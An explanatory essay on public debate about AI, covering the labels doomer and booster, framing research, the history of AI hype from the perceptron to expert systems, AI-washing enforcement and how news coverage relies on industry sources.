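# Hype, Doomerism and the Dismissal of AI Safety Concerns in Public Debate

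## The people who speak about AI and the words they use

Public debate about artificial intelligence (AI) is the argument, in news reports, speeches, open letters, books and social media, over what AI will do, how soon, and what governments and companies should do about it. It spread from specialists to the general public after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. Much of the debate consists of promises, and those that overstate what a technology can do, or how soon, are called hype. Much of the rest consists of warnings. Some speakers warn of existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and their opponents call this doomerism. Others warn of present harms, the damage AI already does, such as biased decisions, fraud, lost work or misuse in war. A good deal of the debate is also about whether the participants are sincere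 and what they stand to gain.

The technology they argue about is improving quickly. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, rates each task by how long it takes a human. On its original chart, the length of task that the best models could finish doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress is fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on such tasks, though probably not able to fully automate AI research. Models are further behind on work that requires judgment. METR's staff found none of the tests that models designed for them useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on the real work of the research institute Epoch AI,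 and none met the institute's standard for an employee.

### Who speaks

Some of the most prominent speakers sell AI or the chips it runs on. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which Amodei left because he thought the company took AI's potential and dangers too lightly. Jensen Huang runs the chipmaker Nvidia. In Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026), Amodei warns that AI could wipe out humanity, and Huang calls this nonsense. Both men profit from AI, so a financial stake does not by itself predict which side an executive will take. Investors also speak about AI, most prominently Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz backs technology companies, and Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator and argues that safety rules would crush small firms.

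The debate also includes researchers who work under the executives at AI companies, such as Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Company researchers and independent academics overlap. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, worked at Google before he began to warn of AI's dangers in 2023. Appeals to "the experts" settle little, because Hinton and the two researchers with whom he shared the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, disagree about those dangers. Yoshua Bengio has joined Hinton's warnings, while Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has spent years calling such warnings overblown.

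Safety advocates campaign against existential risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, heads the Future of Life Institute. In March 2023, the institute published an open letter asking AI labs to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed it. Paid creators are a newer kind of speaker. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British non-profit, drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million.

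The 2023 letter also angered people who work on present harms. They replied that it put speculative risks ahead of damage the industry was already doing, as Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas recount in *Views on AI aren't binary* (2024). Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher, and Meredith Whittaker, who heads the messaging service Signal, are well-known critics of this kind. But people can worry about both present harms and long-term risks. AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy group, says it takes long-term risks seriously and objects only to making human-level or superhuman AI the sole focus.

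The politicians and advisers who speak about AI include David Sacks, who served as the White House's AI "czar" and opposes regulation, and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), an article from the news agency AFP, reports that Andreessen and his allies fund political committees that give to lawmakers of both parties who favor AI growth, and that Anthropic leads an effort to match them. Journalists decide who gets quoted and what the sides are called. AFP described "warring camps" with a cautious middle. Eleven days later, McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, told listeners that the debate had a range of competing voices rather than two opposing sides.

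### Frames and narratives

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that selects what it is about, who is responsible and what should follow. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) gives an example from waste management. In the postwar decades, the phrase "resource recovery" covered both recycling and incineration, which hid the advantages of recycling. When recyclers changed the phrase to "resource recovery and recycling", people began to see a difference without having to learn any new facts about waste, and the recycling industry expanded rapidly.

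The three researchers collected 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024 and 1,391,195 tweets posted by verified accounts up to April 2023 to find the frames people use for AI. Software represented each word as a vector, a list of numbers, so that words used in similar ways were close together, and then looked for clusters. One cluster from Twitter had "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out" near its center, and the researchers labeled it Existential Risk. They raised such topics in 57 interviews with people who work in AI, 30 in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, and 27 in 2023, after it. Thirteen people took part in both rounds.

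One of the three debates that came out of this material is about whether to build AI from the top down, with rules that experts write, or from the bottom up, by letting a system learn from enormous amounts of data. Bottom-up learning has dominated the field for years, yet some interviewees still distrusted it. One, called Diana in the study, complained that her colleagues no longer cared about experiments or causes and "just want to predict". Framing matters outside the laboratory too. Speaking of "emergent abilities" makes sudden progress sound natural, while calling a language model a "stochastic parrot", something that repeats words without understanding them, makes it sound hollow.

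The debate about mind is over whether an AI system is a plain tool, something like a coworker, or something in between. One interviewee, Diana, said she loved her first conversation with a chatbot but was also scared by it. Another, Sergio, thought the talk of coworkers was mostly a marketing ploy. The debate about morality is over whether to slow AI down or speed it up. Much as in the public debate, interviewees who took up moral questions tended to stress either the benefits or the risks, and seldom both.

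Anthis and colleagues also suggest that a frame can backfire. Someone might warn that superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, is coming and that governments must therefore regulate. Listeners may accept the prediction but ignore the call for regulation, and investors may hurry to build it. Their example is Altman, who has said that Yudkowsky's warnings were important in the decision to start OpenAI. This is an anecdote, and the researchers did not measure whether frames change what companies do. They recruited their interviewees from LinkedIn events, so the sample was probably more senior and better connected than the average AI worker, and a single author coded the transcripts. The study is good evidence that people use these frames, but much weaker evidence about the frames' effects.

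A coarser map may be easier to carry around. Gilardi, Kasirzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *We need to understand the effect of narratives about generative AI*, distinguish four stories that people tell about systems that produce text, images or code:

- Existential risk: the next generations of these systems could escape human control, with catastrophic results and, in strong versions, human extinction.
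- Effective accelerationism: developers should move fast, because AI will help solve global problems and the existential risk is zero or close to it.
- Real, immediate societal risks: deepfake pornography, unfair distribution of AI's capabilities and environmental damage are pressing, and talk of extinction distracts from them.
- Balanced risks: both kinds of danger are real, and policy should deal with them together.

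The Hertie School's *Anita Gohdes* (2024), a summary from one co-author's university, notes that these narratives may serve commercial, political, social or moral interests. *The Stories We Govern By*, an analysis of manifesto-style texts, describes three groups, namely existential risk proponents, accelerationists and critical scholars, and includes no balanced group. Fortune (2023) likewise described "at least three extremes", represented by Andreessen, Whittaker and the people trying to ward off doomsday.

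An online essay, *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public*, explains why a debate among three groups is so much harder to follow than one between two. On almost every important issue, two of the groups unite against the third, but the pairs keep changing, so a listener who hears one exchange will get the alliances wrong in the next. Doomers and "realists", the essay's word for people who worry about serious risks but not, for now, about extinction, agree that boosters play down real dangers. Realists and boosters agree that extinction is the wrong thing to discuss. Boosters and doomers agree that machines with human-level general ability may be only years away, and that realists refuse to see it.

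### The labels

In the 2000s, people on internet forums used "doomer" for those who expected oil shortages to bring down industrial society. In talk about AI, it is a mostly pejorative label for someone who thinks AI may well cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Opponents and reporters both use it, though reporters sometimes distance themselves from the word, as Kaste (2025) did by putting "AI Doomers" in quotation marks in a report on Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author. A few people have adopted the label, including Liron Shapira, host of the show *Doom Debates*, who billed himself as the "AI doomer" in a 2025 episode. Most people given the label prefer to say that they work on AI safety.

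The label "doomer" is applied to people with very different views. AFP's list of doomers includes both Amodei, who builds some of the most capable models in the world, and Yudkowsky, who thinks nobody should build them. Some people use the word more strictly, for those who regard extinction as almost certain unless the world radically constrains AI, which excludes Amodei. The two men also differ widely on P(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will lead to an existential catastrophe. Amodei has said 10 to 25 percent and Yudkowsky more than 95, though two such figures need not refer to the same event or period. The term P(doom) seems to come from a comment that a programmer, Tim Tyler, left in 2009 on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in careful reasoning and, increasingly, in AI. It was shorthand and something of an in-joke there. After GPT-4 appeared in 2023, journalists began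 to ask executives for their P(doom), and sceptics now give theirs too, usually as zero or a tiny fraction.

A "booster" promotes fast AI development and expects large benefits from it. In the nineteenth century, Americans used the word for people who talked up their own towns, and it still suggests salesmanship, which may be why critics use it more than boosters do. Andreessen calls himself a techno-optimist. Others call themselves effective accelerationists, or e/acc. That name appeared on Twitter in 2022 as a play on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much research on AI safety. Unlike "doomer", e/acc began as a name its users chose for themselves. Effective accelerationists call their opponents "decels".

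Milder terms also favor one side of the debate. Bristow and colleagues note that calling bias and discrimination "near-term" issues can make those who study them sound short-sighted, while "long-term" reflects well on those who study extinction. If "safety" refers only to extinction, it excludes harms such as a biased police system misidentifying someone.

### Two questions instead of one

People who speak about AI disagree about two questions, how powerful it is or soon will be and how much harm it will do. Someone can judge the power great or modest, and likewise the harm, which makes four positions, all with serious defenders. Newspapers often treat these two questions as one by sorting people into optimists and pessimists.

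Yudkowsky and Soares, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), consider both the power and the danger of AI great. Andreessen, in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), considers the power great but the danger modest, and expects AI to improve everything people care about so long as governments leave it alone. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Gebru and their co-authors, made the opposite view famous, that the power is modest and the danger great. They held that language models string words together without understanding, yet do harm by absorbing prejudice from their training text, using a great deal of energy and misleading readers. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider both modest, though the power is modest only in a relative sense, since they compare AI to the internet and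 to electricity, which changed a great deal. They expect AI's effects to spread over decades and think that ordinary policy can handle most of its risks.

| | Great danger | Modest danger |
|---|---|---|
| Great power | Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Andreessen, *Why AI Will Save the World* |
| Modest power | Bender, Gebru and co-authors, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* | Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI as Normal Technology* |

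When reporters set optimists against pessimists, or boosters against doomers, they usually mean the two positions in the top row, which both assume that AI will be enormously powerful. They leave out the two in the bottom row. This makes Gebru a pessimist like Yudkowsky, although they disagree about what the machines can do, and makes Kapoor look like a mild version of Andreessen. The four narratives of Gilardi and colleagues improve on this by including the critics of present harms, but they too lack an obvious place for Narayanan and Kapoor. The labels describe even the people in the top row poorly. Spencer Kaplan, an anthropologist who studies the AI safety scene around San Francisco, told TechTarget that many of the experts there are both excited and worried.

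The table also helps in interpreting news about capabilities, which bears mainly on the rows. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports gains that are also getting harder to measure. These gains count against the view that language models are mere parrots, which was easier to hold in 2021, but they are much weaker evidence about how dangerous the models are. A biased hiring system harms the people it rejects whether or not it understands anything, and a very capable system might still be safe.

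### Objection and dismissal

An objection to a claim about AI disputes its content or the evidence for it. *Can Humanity Survive AI* reports that in a public debate with Bengio about extinction, LeCun agreed that human-level AI was coming and said, "If it's dangerous, we won't build it." This reply disputes a particular step in the argument, that people would build dangerous AI, and Bengio could answer it. The reply may be too hopeful, since people have built plenty of dangerous things.

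A dismissal rejects a claim because of the speaker's identity, motives or associates, without disputing the claim's content. eNCA reports that Andreessen's circle describes the safety movement as a well-financed doomsday "cult". Even if that description were accurate, it would not show whether engineers can control a superhuman system. Rejecting a booster's forecast because of the booster's shareholdings is also a dismissal.

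Some familiar accusations can be either objections or dismissals. One is regulatory capture, in which an industry or its largest firms shape rules to their own advantage. "This licensing rule would shut out small competitors" is an objection to the rule, while "They only talk about extinction because they want licensing rules" is a dismissal of the warning. Another is criti-hype, the historian Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that accepts a technology's advertised power and so helps to advertise it. A critic who uses the word makes an objection only by showing that the technology lacks that power.

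Motives still matter, because most people cannot check a claim about the inside of an AI company and have to decide whether to trust the speaker. It helps to look for a costly signal, a statement that is more credible because the speaker loses something by making it. A researcher who gives up a salary to publish a warning sends one. A chief executive's warning is harder to judge, because it may also make the product sound impressive.

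## How promises about AI attract money and attention

Investors and governments usually have to fund a new technology before anyone can see it work, so they rely on promises. A small field of research, the sociology of expectations, studies how such promises operate. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) describes the field's method as looking at the future instead of into it. Researchers in the field study what people do with a forecast today, such as raise money or manage uncertainty, rather than whether the forecast is right.

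### From promise to obligation

The Dutch sociologist Harro van Lente described the process in 1993 as a cycle. Someone makes a broad promise, for example that a machine will soon read handwriting. A funder who believes it pays for staff and equipment. The promise then becomes a requirement, because the funder expects results and the engineers have to deliver them. Borup, Brown and colleagues argue in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (2006) that expectations help bring about the future they describe. Such expectations attract allies and build "mutually binding obligations and agendas" (quoted in Nerlich, 2017).

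A promise that attracts money puts pressure on rivals to match or discredit it. Brown and Michael argue that firms push their claims further into the future as competition grows fiercer. Eventually a demonstration, a trial or a paying customer shows whether the technology works. If it works, its promoters can make a larger promise. Funders may leave after a failure, although promoters often keep them by revising the promise.

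It is hard to prove that a promise was bad. *Democracy versus innovation* (2019) points out that when a technology fails, its promoters blame a shortage of resources or an excess of laws, and nobody can rerun the project with a bigger budget to check. Annette Ruef and Jochen Markard, who studied fuel cells, distinguish expectations for a particular product, which change quickly, from expectations for a whole field, which last longer. A company can therefore go bankrupt without much damage to its field's reputation.

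### The perceptron

In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, designed the perceptron, an early neural network. The machine was made of simple connected units that loosely resemble nerve cells. Light sensors sent signals to a layer of "association" units, which sent signals to a response unit. Each connection to the response unit had a weight, and the unit switched on if the weighted signals added up to more than a threshold. The machine raised the weights of the active connections when the unit wrongly stayed off, and lowered them when it wrongly switched on. Rosenblatt proved that this procedure would find the right weights in a finite number of steps if such weights existed, but for many tasks they do not.

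Rosenblatt (1958) announced the design of the perceptron in his laboratory's magazine. He wrote that the world was about to see the birth of a machine that could identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". In principle, it could read print and handwriting and respond to spoken commands. The next stage would be an automatic speech translator, with a robot passenger for spacecraft in the more distant future. Rosenblatt added that nobody could yet evaluate such speculation and that readers should not expect practical applications soon. The results behind these claims concerned squares and circles. He calculated that a small perceptron shown 100 of each should classify a new one correctly 85 percent of the time.

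The Office of Naval Research, which had supported the project since July 1957, held a press conference in Washington on July 7, 1958. The machine did not exist yet, so Rosenblatt simulated it on an IBM computer. After 30 to 40 examples, the simulated perceptron correctly identified whether a square was on the left or the right of its field of view in 97 out of 100 trials. It could not recognize a square as a square wherever it appeared, because it classified images by which sensors they covered rather than by their shape.

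The next day *The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the perceptron to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". On July 13 the newspaper ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*. *The New Yorker* called the machine the first serious rival to the human brain, and a Tulsa newspaper wrote of a Frankenstein monster.

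Rosenblatt later compared the reporters to "a pack of happy bloodhounds". He had a point, since the headlines dropped the words "in principle", but his own article had introduced the perceptron as a machine that responds "like the human mind". The Navy also gained from the publicity. Marshall Yovits, who managed the funding, said years later that a government agency needs press releases to keep public support. The researcher, the funder and the newspapers all had a reason to prefer the bolder claims.

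Rosenblatt's team used the money to build the Mark I, a room-sized machine with 400 light sensors and 512 association units. According to *The machine that learned too early* (2026), it told squares from circles with 99.8 percent accuracy and learned to tell an X from an E after 20 examples. Perhaps a hundred groups began to experiment with similar designs. Rivals responded by attacking the promise. Marvin Minsky of MIT, who had been at school with Rosenblatt, favored symbolic AI, which applies explicit rules to symbols. He and his colleague Seymour Papert set out to prove mathematically what perceptrons could not do. Papert later acknowledged that part of their motive was to stop money going to work they considered misleading.

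In *Undercover Algorithm*, O'Connor (2022) uses declassified documents to show that the CIA's photographic center took up the perceptron in 1963, as the Navy was withdrawing. The center's analysts had more spy-plane and satellite film than they could look at, and John Cain, its head of research, wanted software that would pick out the many pictures in which nothing had changed. But every image first had to be brought to a standard scale and orientation, which was a large part of the work. The center's next research contract, in January 1966, left out the perceptron, and a year later the Mark I went to the Smithsonian.

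The CIA and the Navy had both given up on the perceptron before Minsky and Papert published their book, *Perceptrons*, in 1969. The usual story is that the book killed neural networks by proving that they could not work. Olazaran, who studied the controversy, regards this as an official history that took hold because symbolic AI had won the funding and the authority. The dates support him, at least in the case of the CIA and the Navy.

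Neural networks can now read handwriting, recognize faces and translate speech, the tasks Rosenblatt's article had listed. O'Connor says the 1960s lacked fast processors, cheap storage and large collections of images, and estimates that these took 40 to 50 years to arrive. Rosenblatt was broadly right about what such machines could become but much too optimistic about the one he was building. Being right in the long run was little use to the Navy, which had to judge him by what he could deliver within a few years.

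### Missed dates and lost funding

Other researchers attached dates to their promises. In 1957 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon announced that machines could already think, learn and create, and that in a "visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. He also predicted that within ten years a computer would be chess champion and would prove an important mathematical theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, 30 years after the deadline. Holloway's *The First AI Winter* counts a 2005 proof of the four-color theorem as fulfilling the other prediction, which is generous, since mathematicians had already proved the theorem with a computer's help in 1976. Simon's dated forecasts look worse than his remark about a "visible future" only because readers could check them.

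The most notorious forecast of the period may not be genuine. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years, and saying it would reach genius level within months. Minsky denied having said this, so it would be wrong to count the quotation as one of his failed predictions without mentioning the denial. The article was about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, and the researchers there criticized it heavily. It may still have helped their project by attracting attention. Charles Rosen, who worked on the robot, complained of "a lot of rubbish" but recalled with satisfaction how much notoriety the article had brought them.

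In Britain, the Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill, an outsider, to survey the field. Lighthill saw value in industrial automation and in computer models of the brain, but found that attempts to build general-purpose robots had fallen far short of what researchers had promised. The council published his report in 1973 with replies from AI researchers, and that June the BBC broadcast a debate between Lighthill and three defenders of the field, according to the timeline in KubeDojo's *The Lighthill Devastation*. Lighthill's objection was substantive because it compared results with claims, and it contributed to deep cuts in British funding.

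Popular histories describe a first "AI winter" in the 1970s. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, disputes this in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM. Membership of AI organizations and attendance at conferences grew during that decade, TWiT reported after interviewing Haigh. The downturn was mostly at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, which had grown used to easy government money and whose members later wrote much of the history.

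Haigh places the real winter at the end of the 1980s, after the boom in expert systems. These programs imitated specialists by applying rules that engineers had drawn up in interviews with them. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a boom that went through every step of van Lente's cycle. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford promised that a few hundred well-chosen rules could equal a professional's judgment. The computer manufacturer DEC supplied apparent proof with a system for configuring orders, which started with 480 rules. DEC said that this and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. Then Japan announced an ambitious national computing project, and Feigenbaum campaigned for the United States to match it. In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began a program for which it promised Congress self-driving military vehicles, among other things.

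Some insiders expected trouble. At a conference in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which the vehicles failed, the start-ups collapsed and everyone hurriedly renamed their research projects. Much of this happened. DARPA gave up its flagship vehicle at the end of 1987. Companies found that they had to hire new experts to maintain software meant to replace experts, and by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its own systems. Few other customers could afford that. The problem was the cost of keeping the software correct, which testing its answers would not have revealed.

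The belief that machines would one day think outlasted these disappointments. Simone Natale and Andrea Ballatore, in *Imagining the Thinking Machine*, call it a technological myth, meaning a story that shapes what people hope for and work on, whether or not it is true. They analyzed articles about AI in *Scientific American* and *New Scientist* from the 1950s to the early 1970s. Writers described computers with ideas borrowed from other fields, especially the study of the mind, and treated present limitations as problems researchers would soon overcome. Controversy was also part of the myth, because sceptics who argued at length that machines could never think helped to keep the thinking machine at the center of the discussion. Both magazines were for technically minded readers, so the articles cannot show what the wider public believed, but they do illustrate how a missed prediction date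 could be seen as a delay.

### How wording inflates a claim

John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955 to attract attention and funds to a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Researchers have changed their vocabulary to suit the market ever since. Bernard Widrow of Stanford built a device called the adaline, short for "adaptive linear neuron". When neural networks fell out of favor, his group kept the abbreviation and changed "neuron" to "element".

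In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue that polysemy, where one word has several related meanings, becomes strategic when speakers benefit from two of those meanings at once. For example, an agent in everyday language has intentions and can be blamed for what it does. In computing, an agent is a program that turns inputs into actions, now often a language model that runs in a loop and calls on other software until it reaches a stopping point. A company can attract customers with the everyday meaning and retreat to the technical one if a critic objects. LaCroix and colleagues call this "glosslighting", a blend of "glossary" and "gaslight".

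Their most convincing example comes from research rather than marketing. "Chain of thought" is a technique in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The paper that made it famous left open whether the model was "actually 'reasoning'", but its title declared that the technique "Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models", and far more people read titles than caveats. Once a word has caught on, objecting to it also takes more explanation than using it. Anyone can say that chatbots hallucinate, but someone who denies it on the grounds that chatbots perceive nothing in the first place has to explain a good deal before the denial makes sense.

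The theory is weaker on cause and effect. LaCroix and colleagues hold that such language drives hype and investment, but they collected examples and did not measure what readers take the words to mean or whether investors pay more on hearing them. Experiments on humanlike wording test this more directly. Their definition is also very wide. A term can count as "strategic" without anyone having a strategy, as long as misunderstandings are foreseeable and institutions reward them, which could be said of most technical terms that began as everyday words. "Hallucination" fits the theory badly, since researchers in text processing used it for gross errors as early as 1982, and a word that draws attention to a product's faults seems unlikely to help sell it. "Glosslighting" also has a double meaning, since it suggests deliberate psychological abuse although, according to a footnote, the practice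 need not be deliberate.

A more basic objection is that a word exaggerates only if the machine lacks what the word implies. LaCroix and colleagues regard "agentic AI" mainly as a new label for old designs, but listing a system's parts does not settle what it can do. Programs that finish hours of software work on a user's behalf are agents in at least part of the everyday sense, even if nobody should blame them for their mistakes. The steep rise in METR's measurements makes this objection stronger than it would have been a few years ago. At one point, LaCroix and colleagues also attribute both utopian and fearful talk of superintelligence to the pursuit of capital, dismissing that talk without examining whether it is correct.

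McDermott suggested a more practical check in the 1970s, and LaCroix and colleagues endorse it. Programmers liked to give procedures names such as UNDERSTAND. McDermott advised them to use a meaningless name such as G0034 instead and see whether they could still convince anyone that the program understood something. Readers can apply the same test to an announcement. Described without the words "brain" and "teaches itself", the perceptron of July 1958 was a simulation that could tell left from right 97 times in 100.

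### When promotion becomes a legal matter

Some exaggeration is illegal. "AI washing" means claiming that a product uses AI when it does not, or that its AI does more than it does. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pursues companies that mislead investors, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) pursues those that mislead consumers. Both agencies ask whether a statement about a product was false or unsupported by evidence when the company made it, so they do not have to define "intelligence".

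| Company | Claim | What the agency found or alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia (SEC, 2024) | Its AI used clients' data to guide investments | It had not built that capability | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions (SEC, 2024) | It was the first regulated AI financial adviser | It could not substantiate this | $175,000 penalty |
| DoNotPay (FTC, 2024–25) | It sold a "robot lawyer" | It had not tested whether the service matched a human lawyer | $193,000 payment |
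| Presto Automation (SEC, 2025) | Its drive-through system did away with human order-taking | Most orders needed human help | Cease-and-desist order, no penalty |
| Workado (FTC, 2025) | Its detector spotted AI-written text with 98 percent accuracy | Accuracy on general text was 53 percent | Order to stop unsupported claims, no fine |
| Nate (SEC and prosecutors, 2025) | Its shopping app completed purchases with AI | Workers, many of them in the Philippines, did it by hand | Fraud charges against the founder |

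The penalties are small compared with the money such claims can raise. Albert Saniger, Nate's founder, raised more than $42 million from investors, and prosecutors alleged that the app's actual automation rate was effectively zero. Saniger could go to prison if convicted, and that risk may deter founders more than fines do. The Nate and Workado cases show that enforcement continued after the change of administration in January 2025.

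Both agencies mostly pursue claims about what a product does now, and forecasts carry much less legal risk. A 1995 law protects many forecasts by listed companies if they come with meaningful warnings, and courts tend to treat vague boasts as "puffery" on which no reasonable investor would rely. A founder can go to prison for lying about whether an app works without human help, but runs almost no legal risk by promising that AI will transform every industry within ten years, although that promise may attract far more money.

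### The case against hype, and a reply

Readers therefore largely have to judge the biggest promises for themselves, and two recent books try to help them. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that "AI" is a marketing label for a collection of ordinary automation techniques, and that it leads people to see understanding where there is none. In their view, companies use the label to justify taking other people's writing and art and replacing human services with cheaper substitutes. They argue that automation seldom abolishes jobs outright but often makes them worse. They advise readers to ask exactly what a system automates and why, and to refuse it if the answers are bad. Bender and Hanna think boosters and doomers both make the mistake of treating AI as a single force with a will of its own.

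Narayanan and Kapoor are more selective in *AI Snake Oil* (2024). They reserve the term "AI snake oil" for "AI that does not and cannot work as advertised", and they mainly criticize software that is said to predict what individual people will do. They blame companies for disclosing too little about their models, news outlets for repeating company statements, and researchers for publishing results inflated by "leakage", where a model is tested on data it was trained on. They also accept that computing has become more general step by step, and leave open whether further steps will follow.

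Progress in AI weakens Bender and Hanna's picture of chatbots as mere generators of plausible text, but their questions about who benefits and who does the hidden work still apply. The same progress hardly affects Narayanan and Kapoor's case against predictive software, because a better language model does not make a person's future easier to predict.

The reply to both is that a technology may need bold promises to exist. Van Lente has argued that hype gives a young field legitimacy and direction, and lets investors, engineers and regulators coordinate because they are preparing for the same future. Some promises come true. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as bold ideas of disputed practicality, produced impressive prototypes and reached the market through start-ups with university ties. Relational databases became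 standard in business and made Oracle one of the world's most successful companies. Even failures can be useful. DARPA abandoned its vehicle program, but later self-driving projects built on work the program had funded at Carnegie Mellon.

This is a good argument for tolerating uncertain promises, but a weaker one for tolerating exaggerated ones. People remember the technologies that succeeded and forget those that never found a funder because the money went to a more heavily promoted rival. In the 1980s, industrial robots dominated public and political discussion of automation, while programmable logic controllers, the electronic units that run factory machinery, got far less attention and arguably mattered more. When a boom ends, research funding falls along with commercial investment, as Senator observes in *Implications for AI Research*, which compares the expert-systems boom with the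 current one. Even scientists who never promised much can lose their grants.

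## How news about AI is made and what tone it takes

Most people hear a company's promises through the news, so what they hear depends partly on how journalists work. Researchers have studied AI news mainly by counting whom reporters quote and which dangers articles mention, and by measuring how favorable the articles are. Their findings seem contradictory, because companies supply a large part of the news about AI, yet it has become more negative.

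### From announcement to headline

A typical story begins when a company picks a launch date for a new model and its press office emails reporters a description, some test scores and a quotation from the chief executive. One British technology journalist guessed that at least one email a day mentioned artificial intelligence, according to *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (2019), a study from the Reuters Institute, a center for journalism research at the University of Oxford. Some of the journalists interviewed for the study regularly wrote stories from press releases, while others strongly denied doing so.

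AI product launches are easy for newsrooms to cover because the date is known in advance and there is someone to quote. In Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*, Marisa Porto, who teaches journalism at the University of North Carolina, sees speed as the biggest problem. Companies release products faster than newsrooms can examine them, and a story that runs a day late may hardly count as news. A reporter with a few hours has time to read the company's test scores but not to rerun the tests.

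The reporter also needs a comment from someone outside the company, and the safest choice is a person who has given a good one before, because a new source takes time to find and may say nothing usable. One of the British journalists admitted that broadcasters who find an expert with "a plausible manner" tend to stick with that person for too long. Reporters at tabloids and online-only outlets also have to meet traffic targets, which push them toward subjects that reliably attract readers.

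Some of the journalists reused quotations from other outlets' articles or from press releases, which spreads the same voices further. A tabloid reporter described the practice as "bridging the line with stealing". A reader who sees the same professor quoted in four newspapers may assume that four reporters each chose to call that professor, when perhaps only one did.

A specialist could do more with those few hours, but news organizations were cutting science and technology reporting just as AI became a big subject, as J. Scott Brennen, the lead researcher on an earlier Oxford study, noted in the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. The remaining specialists can have a lot of influence. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) describes a sample of 3,098 articles that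 four American and British outlets published over 11 years. One journalist, Cade Metz, wrote more than 200 of them.

Reporters also watch each other. Charlie Warzel, who covers technology for *The Atlantic*, told Straight Arrow that journalists swarm around a subject because everybody in their social media feeds is discussing it. He defended some of this, saying that when the heads of AI companies tell the public their products will put most people out of work, a journalist has to ask them about it.

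Porto thinks the biggest gap in coverage comes after the launch, when reporters could find out whether the product worked and whether anyone adopted it. By the time those questions have answers, reporters have usually moved on to other stories. This makes exaggeration less risky, because newspaper readers will often hear only the promise, though a funder may eventually notice that it failed.

### Whom reporters quote

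*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018), the best-known study of sourcing, is now mainly of historical interest. It examined eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60 percent of the articles were about new industry products, announcements or initiatives, from smartphones and running shoes to sex robots and brain preservation. Industry supplied 33 percent of the distinct sources, nearly twice as many as universities and six times as many as government. Most of these industry sources were chief executives or other senior managers, and one article in eight mentioned Elon Musk.

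Stories about a product naturally quote the company that makes it, so these percentages alone do not show that the reporters were gullible. Brennen and his colleagues found stronger evidence of uncritical reporting in the content of the articles. Journalists presented AI as a competent answer to problems from cancer to coffee delivery, and rarely asked whether something else might work better. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen reports that Canadian researchers found much the same. Newspapers in Canada treated AI as business news more than as science, and few critics appeared in the coverage.

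The 2019 study found that the academics in the news often had company ties. The researchers took the 150 most cited AI scholars with university addresses in Britain and the same number in the United States, and counted how often 114 news outlets had mentioned each scholar since 1980. The 16 percent with an industry affiliation received 64.8 percent of the mentions but only 18.3 percent of the academic citations. More than half of the scholars received no mentions. The number of academic citations a scholar had made no detectable difference to the number of news mentions.

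The Reuters Institute also estimated that, for academics, an industry tie was associated with about 35 times as many mentions in Britain and 21 times as many in the United States. Those multiples deserve little weight because 12 people received 64 percent of all the mentions, so a few celebrities could account for most of the difference. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since companies like to hire academics who are already famous. One journalist complained that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, had "bought up everybody".

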